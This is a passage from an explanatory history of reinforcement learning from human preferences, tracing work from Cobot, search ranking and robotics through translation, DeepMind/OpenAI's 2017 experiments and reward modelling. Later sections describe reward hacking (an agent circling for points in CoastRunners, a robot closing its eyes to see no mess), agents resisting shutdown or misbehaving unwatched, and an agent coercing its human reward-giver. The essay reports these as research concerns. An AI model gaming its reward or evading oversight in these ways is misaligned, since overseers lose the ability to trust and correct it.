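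The biggest addition is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in mathematics and in code, which can be run to see whether it works. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI (2024), learned from about a million examples of good answers, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that appeared soon afterwards, relied much more on this last kind of training. Its developers continued it until the results stopped improving, and used reward models mostly for general behaviour at the end.

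At DeepSeek, this stage took about 147,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath. The proportion has since grown at many companies. By 2026, some developers were using a great deal of reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each skill, then training a single model to imitate them all. Nvidia combined more than ten specialists this way in Nemotron 3 Ultra. In a conference talk about tasks without checkable rewards, Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, said such rewards had become "the main way that we think about scaling reinforcement learning".

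When a text task has a checkable answer, a program can compute the score, as it always could in Atari games. These tasks don't need judges, but they still need a good starting model. A model that picked tokens at random would practically never solve an equation, so the checker would mark every answer wrong and the model would learn nothing. Lambert says that effective RLHF needs a strong starting model, and the methods that came after it also start with one.

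### Fluent models existed before 2019

The timing is a problem for this explanation, because by 2016 neural networks could already translate and summarise in fluent sentences, and researchers were already improving them with reinforcement learning. Ranzato and colleagues started from a network trained on human examples and gradually let it depart from them. They rewarded it with an automatic score such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Their method improved translation, summaries and image captions. By 2018 this order of training was standard advice, and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) lists a pretrained policy as the preferable starting point for the algorithm.

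Researchers could therefore have replaced the automatic score with human comparisons about three years before Ziegler and colleagues did, and a few groups tried human feedback on translation before 2019. Christiano and colleagues chose robots and games in 2017, although a translation system would have given them a policy that could already write.

One possible reply is that the early models were not good enough. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated reinforcement learning on a model choosing among 30,715 tokens, with the best token starting in second place, third place or lower. After 100,000 training steps, the best token ranked first only if it had started second. Their real translation system ranked the right token first about two thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases, the right token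 ranked fourth or lower. Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73. They concluded that the method is likely to help only when the pretrained model is already nearly correct.

This reply has weaknesses. Choshen and colleagues assumed that each position has exactly one right token, whereas a human judge would accept several. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later took a translation model trained on one collection of texts and applied reinforcement learning on another. Its score rose from 19.7 to 24.3, although ordinary training on human translations reached 28.3. So a model that was far from perfect could still gain a good deal when the new texts differed from the old ones.

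A better reply is that the translation systems of 2016 each learned one task from pairs of source and target texts. Anyone who had such pairs could also score the output automatically, so human judgements were less useful. GPT-2 had learned from general web text and could attempt a summary or continue a story without training for that task. Ziegler and colleagues said they were motivated by tasks with too little training data and no good automatic score. That fits their style tasks better than their summarization tasks, which came with human-written examples.

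Shunyu Yao makes a similar point in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). OpenAI had planned to turn the digital world into games and solve them with reinforcement learning. This worked for a video game and a robotic hand, but OpenAI came nowhere near building agents that could use a computer. Yao argues that OpenAI lacked the prior knowledge that comes from language pretraining, and that this became clear only after GPT-2 or GPT-3. Yao was writing about reinforcement learning in general, so applying the argument to human feedback is an inference.

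Pretraining therefore explains why nobody used human comparisons to teach a model to write when it could only produce random text. It explains the timing less well, because the fluent models of 2015 and 2016 could already write. The timing fits better with the arrival of general-purpose models that could attempt many tasks, and with OpenAI already having people who had worked on the 2017 method when it released GPT-2.

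## Two checks on the explanations: earlier work with text and later work with robots

The first check is whether machines learned from human preferences first in robotics, which depends on what people in other fields were doing before and around 2011. The second check is on the third explanation. If work with text had to wait for pretrained models, then preferences should have become more useful in robotics once robots had pretrained policies, which they have had for a few years.

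### Feedback outside robotics

Cobot, the character that chat users trained with rewards and punishments, worked with text, but Isbell and colleagues did not have it write any. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two users to each other, quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe* to change the subject, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which one user announces a feeling and others who share it join in. The software also counted ordinary chat-room gestures, such as a hug, as weaker signals than the users' explicit rewards and punishments.

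Isbell and colleagues kept a separate policy for each user so that a few enthusiasts could not decide how Cobot treated everyone else. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. Over five months it took 63,123 actions, and at most one in twenty drew a response. Of the 254 users who took part, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random, which gives each action a probability of 0.11. One user, who responded 594 times, loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with a probability of 0.99. Another, who responded 69 times, preferred remarks about the social life of the room, and the probability of choosing those rose to 0.38.

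Cobot learned what its most enthusiastic users wanted, but the experiment was a poor basis for developing a method. The average reward fell even as the policies improved, and Isbell and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in such a community. Using a simulated robot with a hidden score avoids both problems. Cobot therefore fits the second explanation, although it came before the work on robots.

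The next case, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002), used comparisons to improve the order of search results. People rarely agree to grade results, so Joachims inferred the comparisons from their clicks. Someone who clicks on the first, third and seventh links has probably read the second and passed over it, so the third is probably better than the second. For the same reason, the seventh is probably better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. This one search gives five comparisons without asking the user any questions. Joachims didn't treat a click as a sign that a page is good, because most people look at only the first ten or so links and may never see a better one.

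A ranking support vector machine learned from these comparisons to score each link. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how well the words in the link's title matched the query and whether Google had put the link in its top ten. Akrour and colleagues borrowed this technique for their robots, so part of the robot method came from work on text.

Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which reordered the results from five others. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their normal searches, and the program learned from 260 of these. Joachims then merged the learned ranking with Google's into one list, so that people reading down it saw about as many links from each. In 29 of 88 searches, people clicked on more of the top links from the learned ranking, and in 13 they clicked on more of Google's. The rest were ties or had no clicks. The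 users were a small group with similar interests, and the learned score favoured a website with scientific papers. The program also had an easier job than a robot, because it only sorted existing links. The order it chose did not change the situation it would face next, so it didn't need trial and error.

In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) gave much the same reason for wanting comparisons as the roboticists did four years later. An artist designing the look of a surface in computer graphics can recognise the right result, but has to reach it by moving sliders that affect one another in confusing ways. They also mention animated walking, which anyone can judge almost instantly but nobody has captured in a formula.

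Their program showed two images of a sphere, and the user picked the one closer to what they wanted. It chose new images by how much they were likely to improve on the best one so far, similar to the selection rule that APRIL later used for robots. Five people tested the program by looking for a given material among 38. They needed 8.6 choices on average, compared with 17.9 when the program showed images from the settings with the most uncertainty and 18.4 when it spread the images evenly over the possible settings. The program searched for one good image and did not train a policy.

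Cheng, Fürnkranz and their group did train a policy. Robots were only one of their examples, and they relied more on chess and medicine. Fürnkranz and colleagues used the cancer simulator with four possible doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) and six months of treatment. A rule without any weights compared two courses of treatment:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the rule does not rank them.
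- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it is at least as good on both the final size of the tumour and the highest toxicity during treatment.

Under this rule, a course of treatment that ends with a tumour size of 0.5 and a peak toxicity of 1.0 ranks above one with 0.8 and 1.2. The rule does not rank the first course against one with 0.3 and 1.4, which is better for the tumour but worse for toxicity. Nobody has to choose a numerical penalty for a death, but many pairs of treatments remain unranked.

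To train the policy, the program tried two doses ten times each on a simulated patient, using its current policy to choose all later doses. It recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. It then trained six small models on these records, one for each pair of doses, to predict which of the two was better for a patient in a given condition. The new policy gave the dose that was predicted to be better in the most pairs, and the cycle repeated up to ten times. An older version of this procedure learned something about a patient only if one dose clearly beat all the others. With comparisons, the program can still learn that two equally good doses are both better than a third.

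On 200 new virtual patients, the learned policy led to a lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or a random choice of dose. The judgments came from the rule, so no doctor took part. In the first version of this work, Cheng and colleagues had also tested the method on balancing a pendulum and on the mountain car, so half of their experiments used simulated control tasks even though their best examples came from chess and medicine.

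Researchers on spoken dialogue systems also wanted to learn a reward from people's judgements. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, had experts score recorded dialogues, and a program then divided each score among the situations in the dialogue. El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the recordings can come from any policy, good or bad. The owner of a system could therefore have an expert score its old logs, learn a reward from the scores and compute a nearly optimal policy. Their experts scored each run and did not compare runs.

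### Translation before 2019

Translation came closest to the later work with language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) called it a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", because users can give quick, rough ratings while the usual training needs expensive human translations. That was about four years before the language-model papers to which Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name RLHF. "Bandit" in the title means that the system learns only how good its own translation was and never sees the right one.

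Nguyen and colleagues had a program supply the ratings in this study and made it imitate the faults of human raters, who use coarse scales, lean towards one end of them and are inconsistent. The system's scores on the standard automatic measures of translation quality still improved. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018) lists work by Sokolov and colleagues from 2016 as another case of simulated feedback.

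This is a problem for the second explanation. In the summer of 2017, while Christiano and colleagues were testing their method on robots and games with simulated judges, another group was using simulated judges with text. Automatic measures such as BLEU gave translation a known score, and text lacks one only for looser goals, such as writing a cheerful story.

Kreutzer and colleagues moved on to ratings from real people. An attempt to learn from about 148,000 star ratings of some 70,000 translated product titles had been disappointing, so they wanted to know which judgements people can give reliably. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), raters agreed with one another more when they used a five-point scale than when they chose between two translations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0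 for chance agreement, was 0.51 for the scale and 0.39 for the comparisons. The scale figure excludes raters who contradicted themselves, and the comparison figure excludes the translations on which raters were most divided.

Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons more consistent than scores, so the advantage of comparisons may depend on what people are judging. Two clips of a robot often differ in one obvious way, such as whether the robot has fallen over. When two translations of a sentence each have a different small mistake, a rater may find it easier to give both a 3 than to choose between them.

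| Year | Field | Study | Kind of judgement | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Online chat | Isbell and colleagues | Users' rewards and punishments | Trained a policy by trial and error |
| 2002 | Web search | Joachims | Clicks, read as comparisons | Re-ranked links |
| 2007 | Computer graphics | Brochu and colleagues | Choices between two images | Searched for the best image |
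| 2011 | Simulated robots | Akrour and colleagues | Comparisons by a program | Trained a policy by trial and error |
| 2011–2012 | Simulated cancer treatment | Cheng and colleagues; Fürnkranz and colleagues | Comparisons by a rule | Trained a policy by trial and error |
| 2012–2016 | Spoken dialogue | El Asri and colleagues | Experts' scores for whole dialogues | Learned a reward, from which it could compute a policy |
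| 2016–2017 | Translation | Sokolov and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated ratings | Trained a translation system on the ratings |
| 2018 | Translation | Kreutzer and colleagues | People's ratings and comparisons | Trained a translation system on the ratings |

If any human judgement counts, Cobot, a chat system, learned from people before robots did. Search engines and computer graphics also used human comparisons before robotics did. Psychologists had been modelling such choices since Louis Thurstone's work in 1927.

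Work with robots ties for earliest if the definition requires both comparisons between runs and a policy that improves by trial and error. The French and German papers of 2011 both meet that definition, although a program did the comparing in each. The claim that the work began with robots is strongest if people must do the comparing, because the earliest examples are then the e-puck and Baxter trials of 2013. Even then the lead is small, since the 2012 paper on controlling dialogue that Christiano and colleagues cite also worked from preferences.

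The table also supports part of the third explanation. Before the translation systems, none of the programs that dealt with language had to write it. Cobot chose from nine prepared actions, Striver sorted pages that people had written, and the dialogue policies only decided what the system should do next. The translation systems wrote sentences, but only after the usual training on human translations.

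### Robots with pretrained policies

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shorts", and produces movements. Some of these models output each movement as a series of tokens, like text, and others have an extra network that produces continuous motion. Developers start with a model pretrained on general images and text and train it further on large collections of robot recordings. Like GPT-2, the policy can therefore attempt a task before anyone has judged its performance.

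In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started from one of these models, π0.5, whose weights are public. They trained a robot arm on four tasks: putting a cube into the correct one of three bowls, folding a pair of shorts three times, moving toast from a tray to a plate, and laying a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup.

People watched videos of two runs side by side. The usual method asks them to pick the better run overall, but Torne and colleagues found that there was often no good answer. In one run the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it might use the spatula but drop the toast. So they asked people to choose separately on each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. For the toast, people made up their own criteria, using 41 different labels. For the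 shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened at all, then moved on to wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold.

A reward model then scores every run on each criterion. It is a pretrained vision-language model that takes the criterion's name as text input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as the same criterion. Training uses the Bradley-Terry rule, as in 2017, but applies it to each criterion separately.

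Torne and colleagues write the scores of each recorded run into its instruction, for example "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, hygiene: -2.1", where the numbers show how far the run was above or below average. The policy learns to imitate each run given its scores, including the bad ones. When the robot has to do the job properly, the researchers put high scores in the instruction, and the policy produces the kind of run that would get them. They chose this method because the algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used need too many runs for a physical robot. Those algorithms work well in simulation and for language models, where runs are easy to produce.

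The table below gives the success rates in per cent, from 20 runs per method on each task.

| Training | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitating demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall comparison, same number of video pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall comparison, with extra pairs to make up for the single answer | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
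| A comparison on each criterion | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The last method needed between 239 and 325 pairs of videos per task. It took little extra time, because someone who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them. Each answer took a little over half as long as an answer in the usual method.

These results support the third explanation less than they seem to. Ordinary overall comparisons had worked on a simulated robot in 2017 and on GPT-2 in 2019, but here they gave no improvement on average over imitation. A pretrained policy was not enough to make the old method work on these tasks, and the improvement came from asking people a better question. The 2019 style tasks may have been easier to judge because people were looking for a single quality, such as happiness, while a person who watches a robot lay a table has to weigh several.

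Torne and colleagues also ran simulated tasks, for which they trained small networks from scratch. In one task, the robot had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. Imitation succeeded 4 per cent of the time, training on overall comparisons 73 to 79 per cent, and training on comparisons for each criterion 84 per cent, with only 70 pairs of runs. So preferences can improve a robot policy a great deal without any pretraining on general data. The networks did have 300 demonstrations to learn from, however, and they received the exact positions of the objects, so they did not have to interpret camera images. A policy probably needs to be able to do the task right occasionally before it can learn from preferences, and it can get this ability from either pretraining or demonstrations.

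Torne and colleagues did not train the physical robot on the same comparisons without π0.5 as the base model, so their results do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to train a robot model that plans in words. One part of the model turns an instruction like "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into a smaller step, such as "move the green circle near to the green star". Another part turns that step into a movement. The model generates several candidate steps with their movements, and a separate scoring model rates how well the words fit each movement. A training method developed for language models then adjusts the planning part, using the best candidate as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one.

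This is a weak test of whether pretrained robots benefit from people's preferences, because no person made any comparisons and the training changed only the planner's words, not the robot's control of its arm. The planner's steps shared fewer words with human-written steps than they did after ordinary training on examples (a BLEU score of 0.063, versus 0.111). Wulff and colleagues stress that their method needed no further human-written steps and that the errors in the predicted movements stayed about the same.

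However, the predicted movements were poor in every version, including the one that received the human-written steps, so better planning could hardly have shown up in them. Each version's cosine similarity to the recorded movements averaged slightly below zero, where 1 means that the two movements point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The study did not measure success rates on a robot.

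Torne and colleagues also cite work by other groups, including GRAPE (2024), which obtains preferences by asking a vision-language model about the separate steps of a task, and a 2026 paper on teaching a robot to peel with a knife. Physical Intelligence, the company that made π0.5, used no comparisons to train its next model, π*0.6 (2025). It trained that model on whether each run succeeded and how long the rest of the task would take, which resembles training language models on checkable answers. Roboticists did therefore start using preferences with pretrained policies, but they had been using comparisons all along, and nobody seems to have counted whether they now do so more often. The success of RLHF in chatbots could also have encouraged them, whether or not their own models were pretrained.

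### What the shortage of robot data means for the test

Language models learn from text that people had already written, but somebody has to operate a robot to record what it does. Wulff and colleagues attribute some of their method's limits to a shortage of robot recordings with descriptions in words. Torne and colleagues had 100 to 148 demonstrations for each of three physical tasks and none for the cube. They then recorded 128 to 400 runs per task to learn from. At two minutes a run, the 270 runs for laying the table would take nine hours.

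Because of this shortage, the second check can support the third explanation more easily than it can refute it. If preferences greatly improve a pretrained robot policy, that supports the explanation. If they do not, its defenders can reply that the test has come too early, because robot models in 2026 are still worse at handling objects than GPT-2 was at writing sentences. That reply is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any disappointing result. It will no longer hold once robot models have learned from enough data to attempt most household tasks without special training.

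The shortage also supports the second explanation. A language model can produce millions of completions for the reward model to score, just as the simulated robots of 2017 could practise for thousands of hours. Physical robots cannot practise that much, even with a pretrained policy, so researchers still have to use methods that need few runs.

### Results that would count against each explanation

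The roboticists' explanation would be doubtful if hand-written rewards or demonstrations usually did as well as preferences for the same effort. In the trials by Torne and colleagues, they did worse. The methods that learned only from success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. However, to explain why robots came before text, the roboticists' explanation also requires that goals were easier to write down in other fields. Brochu and colleagues' work with artists is evidence against that, as is the cancer simulator.

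The second explanation would fail if researchers had developed the method just as well without easily repeated runs and a known score. Cobot suggests that this was hard to do. The explanation would also fail if text had offered the same advantages early on and researchers had still preferred robots. This partly happened, since translation had a known score and simulated ratings by 2016. Simulators can therefore explain why researchers developed the method on simulated robots instead of physical ones, but they do much less to explain why translation did not make the method widely known.

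The third explanation would be wrong if a model learned to write from people's comparisons alone, without first learning from any text. The 2021 experiment in learning to write from scratch does not show this, because it relied on a pretrained model. A fair test on robots would give the same comparisons to two policies that begin with the same demonstrations, one pretrained on general data and the other not. If the policy without pretraining improved just as much on physical tasks, pretraining could not be the reason learning from preferences worked.

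## The reasons researchers gave, from hard-to-write rewards to safety

The first groups to train machines from human preferences did so because the machines' goals were hard to put into numbers. In the introductions to papers from 2011 to 2018, safety became a stated reason only in 2016 and 2017, and it was never the only one. Researchers expected the method to be useful throughout this period.

### Reasons given before 2016

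In 2011, Akrour and colleagues asked whether a robot could learn "in a simulator-free setting" with a reasonable amount of labour and computing. Their reasons were that swarm simulators were expensive and inaccurate, and that experts could not demonstrate the task. They described swarm robotics as aiming at "robust and reliable robotic systems", meaning that a swarm should work even if some of its robots don't.

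The next year, Akrour and colleagues described the teacher as "a knowledgeable person, only able to judge and rank" what the agent does. Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote that numerical signals often "are not readily available, or are defined arbitrarily". In football, for example, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. They also thought that requiring numbers could waste effort, because looking a few moves ahead in a game may show that one move is better than another long before anyone knows the final result. They cited even the −60 points for a patient's death as an example of an arbitrary number, not as a warning that a program might hurt someone.

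By 2013 Akrour and colleagues in France were stressing "direct and frugal interaction with the human expert". In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), they ranked methods by how much skill each requires. Writing a reward for every situation requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the machine's attempt, and saying which of two attempts is better. They wanted people with limited skill to be able to program a computer.

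Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, presented learning from human preferences as the latest stage in the history of programming. Programmers wrote formal specifications in the 1970s and supplied examples in the 1990s, and in the 2010s they could respond to what the machine proposed. The motivations they listed included "no explicit specification" and "under-specified goal".

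A safety researcher could have used the same two phrases, but would have expected different consequences from a badly specified goal. In the early papers, the result is a robot that learns the wrong thing or nothing, and a designer who has to start again. None of the introductions from 2011, 2012 and 2014 mentions a capable machine doing harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Everyday safety does come up elsewhere in the robotics work. Jain and colleagues taught their checkout robot to keep knives away from people, and Sebag listed hazards among the problems of letting a robot explore. The researchers may have had wider worries, but they did not give them as reasons.

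### How safety became a reason

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to imprecise speculation, and used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to its destination.
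- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous in a factory.

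Amodei and colleagues treated learning from people as part of scalable oversight. The goal might be an office that the user is happy with after inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can inspect it for that long after every practice run. They therefore proposed that the agent should see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. They drew on robotics for their safety agenda, citing a robot hand that Daniel and colleagues had trained with a person's grades. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that progress here would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

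"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also suggested a series of experiments. Researchers could begin with simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward in only 10 per cent of runs, then move to Atari games, and then to harder tasks such as robot locomotion, where a person might give the rewards directly. A year later, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both papers, so the 2017 experiments look like a continuation of the plan, although the 2017 paper does not describe them that way.

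Part of the plan came from Christiano's informal writing. Amodei and colleagues based their discussion of occasional rewards on an essay by one of them in Christiano's online series on "AI control", begun in 2015. Christiano had also proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. This is close to how TAMER picks actions, but Knox and Stone wanted people without technical skill to be able to teach a machine. Christiano hoped that a mistake in defining approval would produce a machine that did poor work, whereas a mistake in defining a goal could produce one that worked against its users.

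In the undated note *Reward engineering*, Christiano suggested training a program to predict human judgements and using its predictions in place of real feedback, which is the basic idea of a reward model. Christiano described such research as broadly useful in AI and especially important for AI control, where many important objectives are implicit or depend on expensive human feedback. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) called producing a reward function the "key challenge" for an aligned form of reinforcement learning.

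Taylor et al. (2016), safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named specifying the right objective as one of two major obstacles to alignment. They also asked how to train agents whose actions an overseer could meaningfully assess.

### Why a slightly wrong reward looked dangerous

One reason is that a reward function gives a robot no incentive to protect anything its designer left out. If the robot earns points only for moving a box, it will break a vase in its path to save even a second. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage.

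Another reason is that training a robot to maximize a measure can break the link between that measure and the goal it stands for. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that robots use more bleach when they clean more. If the designer rewards bleach use, a robot can earn points by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real example. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. They had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it circled, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored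 20 per cent more than human players.

More practice would not have fixed this, because circling earned more points than racing, and a better agent would only have found the circle sooner. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points that guide an agent towards a goal, and explained that these points had changed which policy was best. Suppose that a full race takes two minutes and passes 60 targets worth one point each, while the circle takes four seconds and hits three. In two minutes, racing earns 60 points and circling earns 90. A bonus of 100 points for finishing would make the race worth 160, but if the game lasted ten minutes, circling would earn 450.

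Clark and Amodei called the result harmless in a video game, but they thought it illustrated a general problem. People often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Among other remedies, they suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues also argued that the danger depends on what a system can do. A system that only gives people recommendations has "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas one that controls machinery may do damage before anyone can step in. That gave safety researchers a reason to study agents that act, such as robots and game players, before programs that produce text. Amodei and colleagues did not say this was why language came later, so that explanation is an inference. It also applies only to the safety researchers, who joined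 the work about five years after the roboticists.

Early researchers who argued for human feedback on safety grounds also raised the main objection to it, and they did not regard learned rewards as a complete answer. A neural network trained to predict reward might give absurdly high values to some unusual situations, and an agent could seek these out. If a person supplies the reward instead, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

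### One experiment, introduced three ways

In June 2017, the researchers presented the same experiments in a paper and in two company announcements. They gave their reasons in a different order each time:

| | Paper by Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI's announcement | DeepMind's announcement, by Leike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Complex goals, so that systems can "interact usefully with real-world environments" | Building safe AI systems | The benefits of AI and the need to develop it responsibly, followed by DeepMind's safety team |
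| Result of a wrong goal | Behaviour that earns reward without satisfying people | "undesirable and even dangerous behavior" | "undesirable or even dangerous behaviour" |
| Usefulness | Wider use of reinforcement learning, and teaching by non-experts | Specifying some goals faster and more intuitively than by hand, in a footnote | Teaching by people with no technical experience |
| Ending | Serving "complex human values" instead of simple goals | An invitation to join the safety team | AI that works for all of humanity |

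The word "safety" does not appear in the paper's abstract, introduction or conclusion. In the introduction, the researchers begin with the success of reinforcement learning on tasks that have a clear reward, and argue that handling other goals would "greatly expand the possible impact" of the technique. They turn only then to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives" of AI systems, which they connect to the difficulty of writing rewards, citing *Concrete Problems* among other works. They list four requirements for a solution: it should work when people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, let non-experts teach, scale to large problems, and use little of people's time. The French group had wanted all of these except scaling to large problems, a requirement that reflects the larger simulations of 2017.

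In its announcement, DeepMind also gave safety as a reason for having people judge the agent's behaviour throughout training. They can then notice and correct what it does wrong, which Leike and colleagues called "a crucial part of any safety system".

The paper and the announcements may differ because they were written for different audiences. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference mainly assess technical contributions, so the researchers had a reason to say little about safety there. The companies had a reason to emphasise it in public, and the press did the same, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). Both explanations are inferences. But the companies did not invent the safety motive for publicity, since Amodei and Christiano had been writing about safety before they ran the experiments.

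OpenAI wrote in *Gathering human feedback*, which released software for others to use, that the method was "developed as a step towards safe AI systems" but also suited other problems whose rewards are hard to specify. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the team had taken an ordinary learning system and tried to "build in something that does what we want". On that description, the two motives are hard to separate, since a machine that does what people want is both safer and more useful.

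### Reward modelling as a plan for alignment

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research programme for alignment based on the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They valued reward models for separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

The programme rests on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as they had learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because a bare "yes" gives the judge nothing to check, though asking for an explanation can solve this.

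Christiano and colleagues had wanted agents to learn particular tasks. Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would deal with a whole class of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off, misbehave when nobody is watching or create other agents to help them. In support, they gave a short proof that if some way of behaving avoids all these problems, then there is a reward function that rewards only such behaviour, and an agent that maximises it perfectly will behave well. But to write that function directly, someone would already have to recognise every acceptable course of behaviour, and the proof does not show that a model could learn it from a realistic number of answers.

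Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train an agent on a simpler task and then use it to help judge the next one. To train a program that writes fantasy novels, they might first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, and a person can judge the results. Christiano had outlined a similar cycle in slides from 2017, in which an expert and a weak agent work together to train a stronger one.

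Errors could build up from one stage to the next. If 2 per cent of judgements went wrong at each of ten stages and nobody corrected them, about 18 per cent would be wrong by the end. Leike and colleagues left open whether agents could catch one another's mistakes. They called reward gaming, in which an agent exploits flaws in the reward model, "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach, and cited the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues as an example. They also said success was not guaranteed, and left aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

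Usefulness was still part of the argument, but now as a means to safety. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned ones. They cited answering emails and software engineering as tasks without a ready-made reward, and the BLEU score as a misaligned objective already in common use.

They also suggested that agents that had already learned a broad range of real-world tasks might be easier to align, because such agents might have acquired concepts such as fairness and cooperation. People would then need to give far less feedback to explain what they wanted. In 2018 this was a conjecture about future agents, and the reward modelling experiments they could cite used simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots.

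## How product quality became a reason

In 2018 Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to perform as well as unaligned ones, so that developers would have no reason to choose an unaligned one. Over the next four years, researchers with similar concerns applied human feedback to language models that companies were selling. These researchers began to measure and train for usefulness to customers, and still gave safety as a reason.

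### Two arguments for language

Ziegler and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on human choices in 2019, ended their paper with one argument about capability and one about safety.

The capability argument was that a model that only imitates examples does not learn to correct the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own, and that automatic scores such as BLEU are poor measures of what people want. Conversation is especially difficult because its goal is hard to define without the person taking part, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the model is to end up in a situation unlike its training examples.

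The safety argument was about future systems. Plans for supervising very capable machines, such as recursive reward modelling, depend on communication between people and machines, and people explain complicated ideas in ordinary language. People also tend to express their values in words, whereas most research on learned rewards had used simulated environments.

Neither argument involves customers or products. The capability argument resembles the one the French and German groups made in 2011, when they turned to preferences because they had no good numerical score for the goal.

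### A helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 experiments, founded Anthropic in 2021. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed studying alignment by building a general-purpose text assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its certainty or its abilities. A harmless one avoids insults and discrimination, and politely refuses to help with something like building a bomb. Askell and colleagues admitted that these criteria are ambiguous and sometimes conflict.

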